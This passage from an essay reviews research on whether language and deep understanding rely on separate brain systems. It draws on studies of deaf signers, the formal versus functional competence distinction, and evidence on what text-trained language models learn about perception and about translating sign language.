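These people had used language for decades before they fell ill. Their cases show that an adult can think without a working language system, but not that the same person could have learned to think that way without language. Evidence from deaf people who were first exposed to language late, or had only homesign, suggests that language helps to build some kinds of thought, including reasoning about other minds and handling exact numbers.

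The argument from aphasia is also incomplete. It shows that the language areas aren't needed for thinking in general, but not that they contribute only a shallow meaning when someone understands a sentence.

### Where the information might go

The best evidence for exportation concerns how people think about other people's minds. A small area where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet responds more strongly when people read about what a character believes than when they read a logically similar passage about a physical representation, such as an out-of-date photograph. It responds even when readers have no question to answer, and also during silent films that make viewers think about the characters' thoughts. Language can therefore engage this area, although it is not a language area.

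The evidence for other systems is thinner. People use certain frontal and parietal areas to predict how objects will behave, and these areas respond more to verbal problems about physical events than to ones about social events. Early results suggest that areas involved in navigation respond to descriptions of places. In a 2004 study, reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated areas in or next to those that move the mouth, arm and leg. But some later effects of this kind appeared only in particular tasks, and others failed to replicate. Nobody knows whether a vivid description of a face activates the face area.

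Casto and colleagues also cite a 2013 study that found people can understand descriptions of motion without activating the visual areas that respond to motion. This counts against the view that understanding a sentence means re-creating what it would be like to see the event. The study doesn't show that someone who had never seen, felt or made a movement would understand the description equally well.

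Casto and colleagues acknowledge that much remains untested, including whether exportation is the rule or the exception in everyday conversation, and whether the language system sends information only to the relevant area or to every area at once. Activity in another system also doesn't prove deep understanding, since a distracted listener may try to picture a scene and fail.

The most serious problem for the exportation hypothesis is that researchers have no agreed way to measure how deeply someone has understood a sentence. Without one, nobody can look for people who understand deeply without exportation, whose existence would refute it. There is also a risk that "deep" will come to mean whatever happens outside the language areas.

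Signing would be a good test, though Casto and colleagues mention it only in passing. Classifier constructions produce extra activity in the parietal lobes, which on their view could reflect a model of the scene that the brain builds after the language system has processed the signs. The Polish study of a long signed story is consistent with this, because parietal activity was most similar across viewers when the story was intact.

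It is harder to explain how information about the exact position of the hands reaches the parietal lobes. A system that tracks patterns of word use seems badly suited to conveying that a pen is two centimetres from the edge of a book. If that information goes straight from visual areas to parietal ones, then part of a signed sentence bypasses the language system, and the claim that all linguistic input passes through it first is too strong.

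### Formal and functional competence

The contrast between shallow and deep is closely related to the one between formal and functional competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, by Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, including Fedorenko and Ivanova. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, including its sounds or sign parts, word structure, grammar and word meanings. It is close to what linguistic competence means in the argument from signers. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and a sense of what other people want.

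The sentence "The bridge holds forty tonnes, so the sixty-tonne lorry can cross safely" has no errors in grammar or word choice, but its reasoning is wrong. The writer has shown formal competence but failed at functional competence.

Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal from functional competence because the two rely on different mechanisms in the brain. In 2023 they judged that language models were surprisingly good at formal competence, but that their functional competence was "spotty" and often needed special training or help from other software.

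The left frontal and temporal areas that signers and speakers share mainly support formal competence. If Casto and colleagues are right, the studies of signers provide evidence that grammar and word meaning work through any channel, but little evidence about understanding in the fuller sense.

### Signers who reason with pictures

Kuniyoshi Sakai's group in Tokyo, which also ran the three-level study of Japanese Sign Language, rejects such a sharp separation between language and thought. For *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (2025), Hino, Umejima and colleagues scanned 18 people who had used Japanese Sign Language from birth, 12 of them deaf and six hearing. The participants solved picture puzzles that contained no writing, and had ten seconds to choose one of three answers.

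The researchers argued that some puzzles need the same operations as language: nesting (applying a rule again to its own result), relating things as a sentence relates a verb to its subject and object, and representing an event as a whole, as a clause does.

| Puzzle | What participants did | Operations it needs, according to Hino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Chose the missing picture in a three-picture story | All three |
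| Fill-in | Chose the missing piece of a picture | None |
| Rotation | Matched an object to a turned version of it | Nesting and relating, in part |
| Sequence | Completed a series of diagrams | Nesting |
| Analogy | Found a pair related like another pair | Relating |

Compared with the fill-in puzzles, sequences activated a left premotor area just above Broca's area, its counterpart on the right, and some areas further back. Analogies activated the left inferior frontal gyrus. The story puzzles activated all of these frontal areas and the back of the temporal lobes on both sides. The left inferior frontal gyrus and the temporal areas were also active when the participants watched stories in Japanese Sign Language. Hino and colleagues conclude that language and thought share three systems.

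Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, since the analogies were the easiest puzzles and still activated a language area. The group also rightly points out that psychologists often class putting pictures in order on an intelligence test as non-verbal because the task contains no words, although test-takers may well be silently telling themselves the story.

The same point is a problem for the study, because Hino and colleagues assume that participants used inner language equally in all five kinds of puzzle. People surely narrate more to themselves when they look at three pictures that tell a story than when they look at a picture with a piece missing. The classification in the table is also the researchers' own, and someone could describe a series of diagrams without calling it linguistic. Finally, the group compared average brain maps, which can make neighbouring areas look like one.

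Even if the overlap is real, it may show only that language areas are also active when people reason about pictures. Casto and colleagues accept that pictures and silent films produce some response in the language system, though a much weaker one than words do. They cite an earlier study in which Ivanova and others concluded that the system takes part in understanding events without words but isn't required for it.

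Studies of patients with brain damage could decide between the two views. If the left inferior frontal gyrus supplies an operation that analogies need, signers with damage there should struggle with picture analogies as well as with signing. If they solve the analogies normally, the overlap on the scans is probably incidental. Existing reports of aphasic people who reason well support separate systems for language and reasoning, at least in adults. Reasoning could still depend partly on this area, because many strokes spare some of it and the right hemisphere may take over some of its functions.

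### Does the whole brain process language?

Other researchers think it is a mistake to look for a language system at all. In 2025, one group argued that language is widely distributed throughout the brain, and another argued that the supposed language regions are artefacts of averaging different brains. Some findings support them. Vectors from language models predict activity across much of the cortex while people listen to a story, and many areas outside the usual language network respond more to a coherent story than to a scrambled one.

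Casto and colleagues reply that exportation predicts these results. If the language system passes information from a story about a chase to areas that deal with space and movement, those areas will respond to the story. These areas also respond to pictures and films, so they are no more part of the language system than of the visual system.

Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *The extended language network*, tried to measure how far the language network extends across the brain. They scanned 772 people reading English sentences and strings of made-up words, and located the responsive areas separately in each person because averaging across people can blur them. Some participants also listened to passages from *Alice in Wonderland* or did a hard memory task with locations on a grid.

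The team found 17 areas outside the usual frontal and temporal network that responded to both written and spoken language, and most of them responded more to language than to the memory task. They included areas in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in the cerebellum. Altogether, the language-selective areas made up about 3.5 per cent of the brain's grey matter, roughly the volume of a large strawberry.

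This is strong evidence against the claim that language regions exist only in averaged maps. It is weaker evidence about how much of the brain takes part in understanding, because reading unconnected sentences gives people little reason to build a mental model of what they read. "Selective" also means only that an area responded more to language than to one other task. The study used print and speech, so it can't show whether the same 3.5 per cent handles signing. Some signers' language areas also responded to gestures, which suggests that the boundaries may depend partly on experience.

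The two sides disagree more about what to call the brain activity than about where it occurs. Under either definition of language, the overlap between signers and speakers does not show that understanding can do without the areas for perception and movement. If language is confined to a small network, much of understanding lies outside what the studies of shared areas have tested. If language includes the rest of understanding, it includes the areas for perception and movement, and signers and speakers share only part of it.

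### Why the brain's limits need not be a model's limits

The human language system's resemblance to GPT-2 does not show that all text-only models are shallow, even if the language system itself is. The resemblance was to small, early models, and a computer need not divide its work the way the brain does.

The human language system processes language only about a sentence at a time and can leave reasoning to other brain areas. A text-only model has one network for everything, and training penalises every bad prediction, whatever caused it. For example, a text might begin, "The bridge holds forty tonnes and the lorry weighs sixty, so the driver". A network that has learned only which words tend to occur together might give "crossed" and "turned" similar probabilities, while one that can compare the two weights will favour "turned" and so have a lower loss. Training therefore encourages the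 model to develop abilities that the brain keeps outside its language system, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Casto and colleagues cite evidence that models trained only on text can develop separate internal parts for language and for other kinds of thinking, without anyone building those parts in. They leave open whether a model needs added components for deep understanding. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) suggests that if language and other kinds of thinking are not separate in current models, developers may need new designs or training methods to separate them. Separating them might make models better or more like people, but a machine could also reason well with the two mixed together.

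Some text-only models are also no longer trained only to predict what people write. R1's training, for example, used software tests, which gave it more to learn from than the patterns of language use that define shallow understanding.

### A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

The 2023 judgment that language models reason unreliably is out of date in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

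In a unique game, a solver has to give each of many variables a value from a fixed list. Each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold together, a solution is easy to find, because choosing one value settles all the values linked to it. The conjecture is about games in which every solution has to break a few rules.

The proof gives an efficient way to turn any case of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a unique game. For any ε and δ between 0 and ½, and a long enough list of values, the largest share of rules that anyone can satisfy is

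at least 1 − ε if the 3-SAT problem has a solution,

at most δ if it has none.

If ε and δ are both 0.01, a program that could distinguish games that are 99 per cent solvable from games that are at most 1 per cent solvable could also solve 3-SAT. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimisation problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than a standard method gives is therefore as hard as solving the hardest problems of this type.

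OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reports that this version covers the full statement in 475 files and proves several major earlier theorems from scratch. It also describes a new device at the centre of the proof, and an initial search found no match for this device in earlier work. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it.

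Formal competence alone could not produce this proof, because it required long chains of correct reasoning, which Mahowald and colleagues count as functional competence. If anything, the model was better at the mathematics than at explaining it, the reverse of the fluent but unreliable models the distinction was meant to describe.

However, the proof does not show what a model can learn from text alone. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* refers only to an "internal frontier model" and doesn't disclose its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on vision, so at least one model the company released in the same period handles images, and the internal model may well do so too.

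Pictures probably contributed little to a proof about unique games, so the result still makes it less plausible that this kind of reasoning needs rich perception. But mathematics is also the subject where a lack of contact with the world should matter least. Chalmers chose it for his imagined thinker without senses for much the same reason. A model could be excellent at proofs and still poorly understand what wet glue feels like or how a coconut catapult would behave.

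## What models trained on text learn about perception and about signing

People have written a great deal about glue, smells and colours, so a text-only model has plenty to learn from even though it has never touched, smelled or seen anything. Experiments can measure how much of this knowledge a model picks up. Other experiments connect text-trained models to video of people signing, and these come closest to testing whether a machine can apply what it learned in one channel to another.

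### Rating words for smell, touch and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four language models to rate about 4,442 words, a task that psychologists had already given to thousands of people. Some questions were about emotion, size, or how easy a thing is to imagine. Others were about how much people experience a thing through each of six senses, or through actions with five parts of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

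The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The two text-only models did as well as a person in 6 of 14 comparisons on seven features that don't directly concern the senses or movement, such as emotion, but in none of the 22 comparisons on features that do. GPT-4 did as well as a person on all of those seven features, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. Gemini, despite its training on images, did not do as well as a person on any sense or body part.

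Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis to compare how models and people group words when several features are considered together. The models matched people best on features unrelated to the senses or movement. The OpenAI models did only slightly worse on sensory features but much worse on movement features. The Google models matched people about equally poorly on both.

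Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements in writing, or that concepts of movement depend more on having a body. But a model doesn't need a body to rate how strongly people experience something through, say, the feet. It could learn that from reading about kicking. PaLM's movement ratings hardly correlated with individual people's, which looks more like a problem with the task than a lack of relevant text. The models also date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores may be a poor guide to what a better model could learn from text.

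A high score would be limited evidence too. A model can correctly report that people experience roses through smell without knowing what a rose smells like. The human ratings are public, so they may also have been in the model's training data. The researchers got similar results when they repeated part of the test with other sets of ratings, but those sets were public as well.

The evidence on image training is only suggestive, because the models compared differed in much more than images and the companies disclosed little about their training. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the features that people's ratings linked closely to vision. This link accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM. A controlled experiment would train the same model twice, with and without images.

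### Colour, space and pitch

Earlier studies found more perceptual structure in text than many people expected. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared models' vectors for colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours. Words for similar colours tended to have similar vectors, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. The models had learned only from text, so the structure must have come from how people write about colours.

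In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could connect its words to something new. They described small grids in text, with a 1 marking one position among 0s, and gave GPT-3 examples labelled with words such as "left". The largest version could then apply related words, such as "right", to new grids. It could do something similar with colours written as numerical codes. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated the whole space, so it wasn't just repeating grids from its training data.

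This result bears on the problem of swapped "left" and "right" labels. If the model has already learned how the directions relate, a few examples may be enough to settle which side is which. This gives some support to the view that text supplies most of the structure and leaves only a small gap. But the gap remains, and the grids were themselves text.

Raja Marjieh and colleagues later asked models to judge how similar pairs of stimuli were, across colour, pitch, loudness, taste, timbre and speech sounds. The models received only written labels, such as a colour code or a frequency. Their judgements correlated with people's for all six, and reproduced the colour wheel and the similarity people hear between notes an octave apart. GPT-4's training on images didn't bring an improvement specific to colour, which is a reason for caution about the later result from Xu and colleagues.

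Learning from text seems to help a model reason about images more than it helps the model perceive them. In 2025, Junlin Han and colleagues ran more than 100 controlled experiments in which they varied the text a model learned from before it received any images. Text about code, mathematics and science helped the model most in reasoning about images later. The ability to perceive what was in an image came less clearly from any one kind of text, and depended more on the visual network and the training with images.

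In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models trained on text and models trained on images are coming to represent the world in the same way. Using captioned images, they checked whether a language model represented items as similar when a vision model did. The match was closer for better language models, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers were unsure whether to call that strong. The score is well above chance but far from showing that models learn the same things from text and images.

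### What blind people know about appearance

People who are blind from birth also learn about colour and appearance without seeing them. Marina Bedny and her colleagues have studied what blind people know about these and how they learn it.

In a 2019 study, blind and sighted adults compared animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed well about shape and texture and least about colour. Colour is the easiest of these features to put into words, so this result is surprising if blind people learn about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them. Bedny's group concluded that blind people often work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example, someone who knows that an unfamiliar animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings.

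A second study, in 2021, found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to name a particular object's usual colour, but understood just as well how colour works. Both groups thought that two fruits of the same kind would probably share a colour and that two cars might not. They gave similar explanations, and they made similar predictions about invented objects on an imaginary island.

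These findings give some support to the case for text-only models, because they show that a person can understand a good deal about colour, including causes as well as facts, without any experience of it. Critics who deny that a model knows anything about colour simply because it can't see have to explain why the same doesn't apply to a blind person.

But blind people have ways of learning that a text-only model lacks. They can feel feathers and fur, hear how large an animal is, and learn about shapes and surfaces by handling objects. They can ask a sighted friend what something looks like and follow up if the answer makes no sense. They also know from their other senses what it means for a thing to have a perceptible quality. A model has far more text instead. It may be better than many blind people at stating that flamingos are pink, yet have learned this in a completely different way.

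### Do images improve a model's language?

If language needs perception, models that learn from images as well as text should become better at language. So far, controlled experiments have found little sign of this for grammar.

In 2023, Theodor Amariucai and Alex Warstadt trained versions of one model with different amounts of text and images, to see whether images could make up for missing text. The images neither harmed the model's language nor consistently improved it. In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, no entry in the track for models that also learned from images beat the organisers' baseline models.

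In 2025, Ece Takmaz and colleagues found that models trained on images in this low-data setting tended to do worse than text-only models on tests of grammar. Combining their parameters with those of a text-only model recovered some of the lost performance. The most likely reason for the weaker grammar is that captions are short and repetitive, so a model that spends part of its training on them gets less practice with complicated sentences.

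Images help more with words. Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues reported in 2024 that images helped models learn word meanings when there was little text, but the benefit faded as the amount of text grew. In 2025, Yulu Qin and colleagues compared closely matched models with and without image training on questions such as whether a particular kind of animal is a mammal. Image training improved the answers, apparently by helping models use the information they already had about categories rather than by changing that information.

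These experiments are consistent with studies of deaf and blind people, which suggest that grammar doesn't depend on any one sense. They are weaker evidence that perception is irrelevant to language, because a captioned still picture is a poor substitute for a child's experience, which includes moving around, handling things and talking with people about them. Comparable experiments with sound seem to be rare.

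### Turning film of signing into units for a language model

A deaf person who knows ASL well can use it to learn written English. Similarly, a model that handles written language well might be able to draw on that ability to learn to follow signing.

In 2024, Gong, Foo and colleagues, in *LLMs are Good Sign Language Translators*, tried this with LLaMA, a text-trained model from Meta. They kept LLaMA frozen, which means that nothing inside it changed during the experiment. Everything that had to be learned about signing went into a separate system that converts film into something LLaMA can process. It works in five steps:

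1. The system cuts the film into overlapping clips of 13 frames and turns each clip into a vector, *z*.
2. It replaces each vector with the nearest of 256 learned codes, s₁ to s₂₅₆. The number of the chosen code is j = arg minᵢ ‖z − sᵢ‖², which simply means the *i* that gives the smallest distance.
3. It removes repeated codes, so that slow and fast signers produce similar sequences. When a code lasts unusually long, it adds a marker, because speed can carry meaning. In ASL, signing UGLY quickly can mean "very ugly".
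4. It groups codes that often occur together into longer units, much as letters form words, and looks for a vocabulary that is predictable without being too large.
5. A small network converts these units into vectors of the kind LLaMA uses for text. Training pushes the units as a group towards the region that LLaMA's word vectors occupy.

The system learns its codes from video by training to distinguish the clip that comes next from several wrong ones. It later trains on video paired with written translations.

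Gong and colleagues tested the system on German Sign Language weather forecasts, using a measure called BLEU. BLEU checks how many short runs of words in a translation also appear in a reference translation:

BLEU-4 = 100 × b × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼.

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on. The term *b* is a penalty for translations that are too short. The system, which did not use glosses, scored 23.4. The best earlier systems scored 21.4 without glosses and 29.0 with them.

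The score fell to 10.4 when the researchers replaced LLaMA with a small text generator, and to 10.6 when they left out the step that moves the units towards LLaMA's word vectors. It was 22.5 when they replaced LLaMA with T5, a smaller text-trained model, so the size of the language model mattered less than one might expect.

Gong and colleagues deliberately gave the film a structure like that of writing, with a fixed set of symbols in a single line that combine into longer units. This was sensible engineering, but because they imposed the structure, it isn't a discovery about signing, or evidence that LLaMA recognised in signing the structure it had learned from text. Each symbol also represents a slice of time, whereas the parts of a sign occur together. Nobody has shown that the system's units correspond to signs or parts of signs.

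### Knowing the language or guessing the forecast

A text-trained model could also raise the score by predicting the usual wording of German weather forecasts. The forecasts in this test use fewer than 3,000 different words, and many of their sentences are nearly formulaic. If the visual system recognizes only the signs TOMORROW, NORTH and RAIN, a model that has processed thousands of forecasts can turn them into a fluent sentence, much of which will match the reference.

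*Grounding or Guessing?* (2025) checks for this by hiding or altering the film and measuring how much the probability of each word in the translation changes. If a word is just as likely without the film, the model probably guessed it from the surrounding words. Across several datasets and model designs, translations that made little use of the film were more likely to contain invented content. Systems that translate film directly into text, without glosses, were especially prone to inventing content.

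*SignBind-LLM* (Thomas, Fish and Bowden, 2025) uses separate networks to recognise signs, fingerspelling and lip movements, then combines their output into a line of glosses, which a language model turns into English. It scored 22.1 on How2Sign, a collection of ASL videos, but only 6.8 on BOBSL, a large collection of British Sign Language from television. Both scores were well above those of earlier single-network systems.

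The language model in this system learned from pairs of English sentences and glosses. GPT-4o, rather than a signer, made the glosses from English subtitles by dropping words such as "the" and changing the word order. The model therefore learned to undo GPT-4o's rewriting of English. That may be useful for translation, but it isn't evidence that the model learned anything about the grammar of ASL or BSL.

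Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Model for Gloss-Free Video Sign Language Translation*, ask whether a text-trained model can learn to understand the grammar of signing with a little extra training. They attached a visual network to LLaMA 2, adjusted the language model slightly, and got translation scores competitive with other systems. They conclude that such models have strong potential to understand visual grammar. However, the scores come from German weather forecasts and a collection of everyday Chinese signing, and a translation score can't show whether the model understood the grammar or guessed well.

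A more convincing test would use sentences that are easy to sign but unlikely in text. A signer could show a postman biting a dog, then reverse the direction of the verb to show the dog biting the postman. If a system translates both as the dog biting the postman, it is relying on what people usually write. If it translates both correctly, and does so for many verbs it hasn't seen in training, it has learned something about how signers mark who did what to whom.

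### What glosses leave out

Researchers can avoid the problem of vision by giving a model glosses instead of video. İnan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2025) did this in *SignAlignLM*, using a version of LLaMA 3 and the same German forecasts. They scored the translations with BLEU-1, which counts only matching single words. The model scored 24.5 when told only to translate the glosses. Adding rules about how glosses work lowered the score to 22.8, while adding a single worked example raised it to 27.1.

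Further training on thousands of glossed sentences also produced a score of 27.1, no better than the one example. GPT-2, which the researchers trained on the glosses with no earlier training on text, scored 3.1. So earlier training on text clearly helps. But the glosses were German words in a different order, and a model already trained on German could do fairly well by rearranging them and filling the gaps. The paper also reports a score of about 12 for the same basic model in another comparison, so small differences between the prompts don't mean much.

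A related model called LLaVA, given video instead of glosses, scored 2.1 before training and 12.8 after. İnan and colleagues suggest that the way they sampled the video may partly explain the low scores. The video ran at 25 frames per second and they gave the model one frame in every 50, so it received one image every two seconds, long enough to miss several signs. A fluent signer would also do badly with so few frames, so this result is nearly useless as a measure of linguistic competence.

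Glosses leave out much of a sign language. *SignGPT and the Visual Language Toolkit* (Brown, Ranum and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from earlier research, that only about 60 per cent of spontaneous BSL consists of signs one could find in a dictionary. Most of the rest is pointing, acting out what someone did, and signs that depict objects and their positions, including classifier constructions. Glosses record these, and grammatical facial expressions, crudely or not at all. İnan and colleagues also tried adding intensity markers to glosses, but these capture only one kind of information that the face and body provide.

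This limits what success with glosses can show. A model that turns TOMORROW NORTH RAIN into good German has handled the part of signing that most resembles writing. Glosses leave out most of the grammar that signers express with the face and with space, and these are the parts of signing for which brain studies find the clearest differences from speech.

### Recognising signs without being taught

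Other researchers have shown signs to general-purpose models that can process images, without training them for the task. These models aren't text-only, but they learned about language mostly from text. The results so far are poor, at least when the models have to rely on video.

| Test | Best model tested | Model's score | Chance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an ASL sign from film, with no list of options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | Close to 0% | 90% for a system trained on these signs |
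| Guess a Dutch sign's meaning from film, with 96 options | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 1% | 42% for hearing people who don't sign |
| Choose a Chinese sign's meaning from film, with four options | GPT-5 | 57% | 25% | 97% for people who know the language |
| Choose a Chinese sign's meaning from a written description, with four options | GPT-5 | 90% | 25% | 97% for people who know the language |

*Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Javorek, Honzík and colleagues, 2026) reports the ASL test, which used 668 clips of 300 signs. GPT-5 named up to 16 per cent correctly, and no model with publicly available weights reached 2 per cent. When the researchers listed all 300 possible answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved to 32 per cent, but Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the open models, chose the first word on the list, ABOUT, for 457 of the clips.

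A low score here is weak evidence that competence in one language doesn't carry over to another. A hearing person with perfect English and eyesight would also fail to name most ASL signs on first seeing them, because they haven't learned the vocabulary. The higher scores are also hard to interpret, since the companies don't say whether their training data included film of signing, or even these clips.

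*The Visual Iconicity Challenge* (Keleş, Özyürek and colleagues, 2025) set a fairer task by asking models to guess what signs mean from how they look. It used 96 signs from Sign Language of the Netherlands, two-thirds of which resemble what they mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed 28 correctly. Four hearing people who knew no sign language each saw a quarter of the signs, and together they guessed 40. A deaf signer of Turkish Sign Language who didn't know the Dutch one guessed 57. Knowing one sign language may therefore help with another, although only one signer was tested.

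Keleş and colleagues also asked the models to describe the signs. Like children learning to sign, the models were better at identifying where a sign was made than which handshape it used. Across 17 models, those that described the form of signs better also guessed more meanings correctly, with a correlation of 0.90. This suggests that misperceiving the hand accounts for much of the models' difficulty with meaning, though stronger models are probably better at both tasks for other reasons too.

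People in the study thought signs that imitate an action, such as brushing teeth, looked more like their meanings than signs that show an object's shape. Most of the open models had the opposite preference, and the leading commercial models showed little preference. The models received only eight frames of each film, which may have made shapes easier to recognize than actions. But the result also fits the finding that text-trained models match people least well on movement.

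### Is the problem competence, vision or data?

The Chinese test is the best attempt to separate these explanations because it presents the same signs in different forms. *CNSL-bench* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on written descriptions, drawings and film of 6,707 signs from the national dictionary of Chinese Sign Language. GPT-5 scored 90 per cent on the descriptions, 67 per cent on the drawings and 57 per cent on the film, while people scored about 97 per cent on all three. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason hardly improved its score on the film.

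Part of the gap comes from clues in the descriptions. The description of "laptop" mentions fingers tapping as if on a computer keyboard, and the one for "sign language" states that the movement indicates signing. A model can answer such questions without knowing any Chinese Sign Language. The 90 per cent figure therefore overstates GPT-5's competence in signing, though it does show that GPT-5 can infer a likely meaning from a description of the hands.

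Several models that were shown a film of the sign for "laptop" chose "because" as its meaning. One described the hands as crossing, and another described one hand as a foundation for the other, though the signer did neither. When given the right description, models easily chose the right answer. In cases like this, the failure clearly begins with vision, and the language model then produces a plausible explanation based on the mistake.

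Vision isn't the whole explanation, because specialised systems can recognise 90 per cent of the signs in the ASL test from similar film. A network can learn to do this from labelled examples, but general models have probably had few. Brown and colleagues report that researchers have annotated only about 15 per cent of the film in the main BSL collection. Much of the other available film shows live television interpreters, whose signing may follow the structure of the spoken programme and differ from ordinary conversation.

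These failures seem to come mainly from a lack of suitable training, and weak perception of movement makes them worse. They don't show that what a model learns from text is useless for signing. The tests also can't show that it would be enough, because single signs involve almost no grammar. Newer models will probably score higher, but mostly because of better visual perception or a larger vocabulary of signs.

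Text-trained models improve sign translation, but it is hard to tell why. Some of the benefit may come from general knowledge of how sentences work, and the rest comes from knowing what people tend to write. Researchers could separate the two by training one model on ordinary text and a second on text with the word order scrambled, leaving a third without text training, and then teaching all three signing from the same video. If knowledge of sentence structure carries over, the first model should learn the grammar of signing fastest, including the parts expressed through the face and the use of space. No one seems to have run this experiment, and collections of suitably annotated video are still very small.
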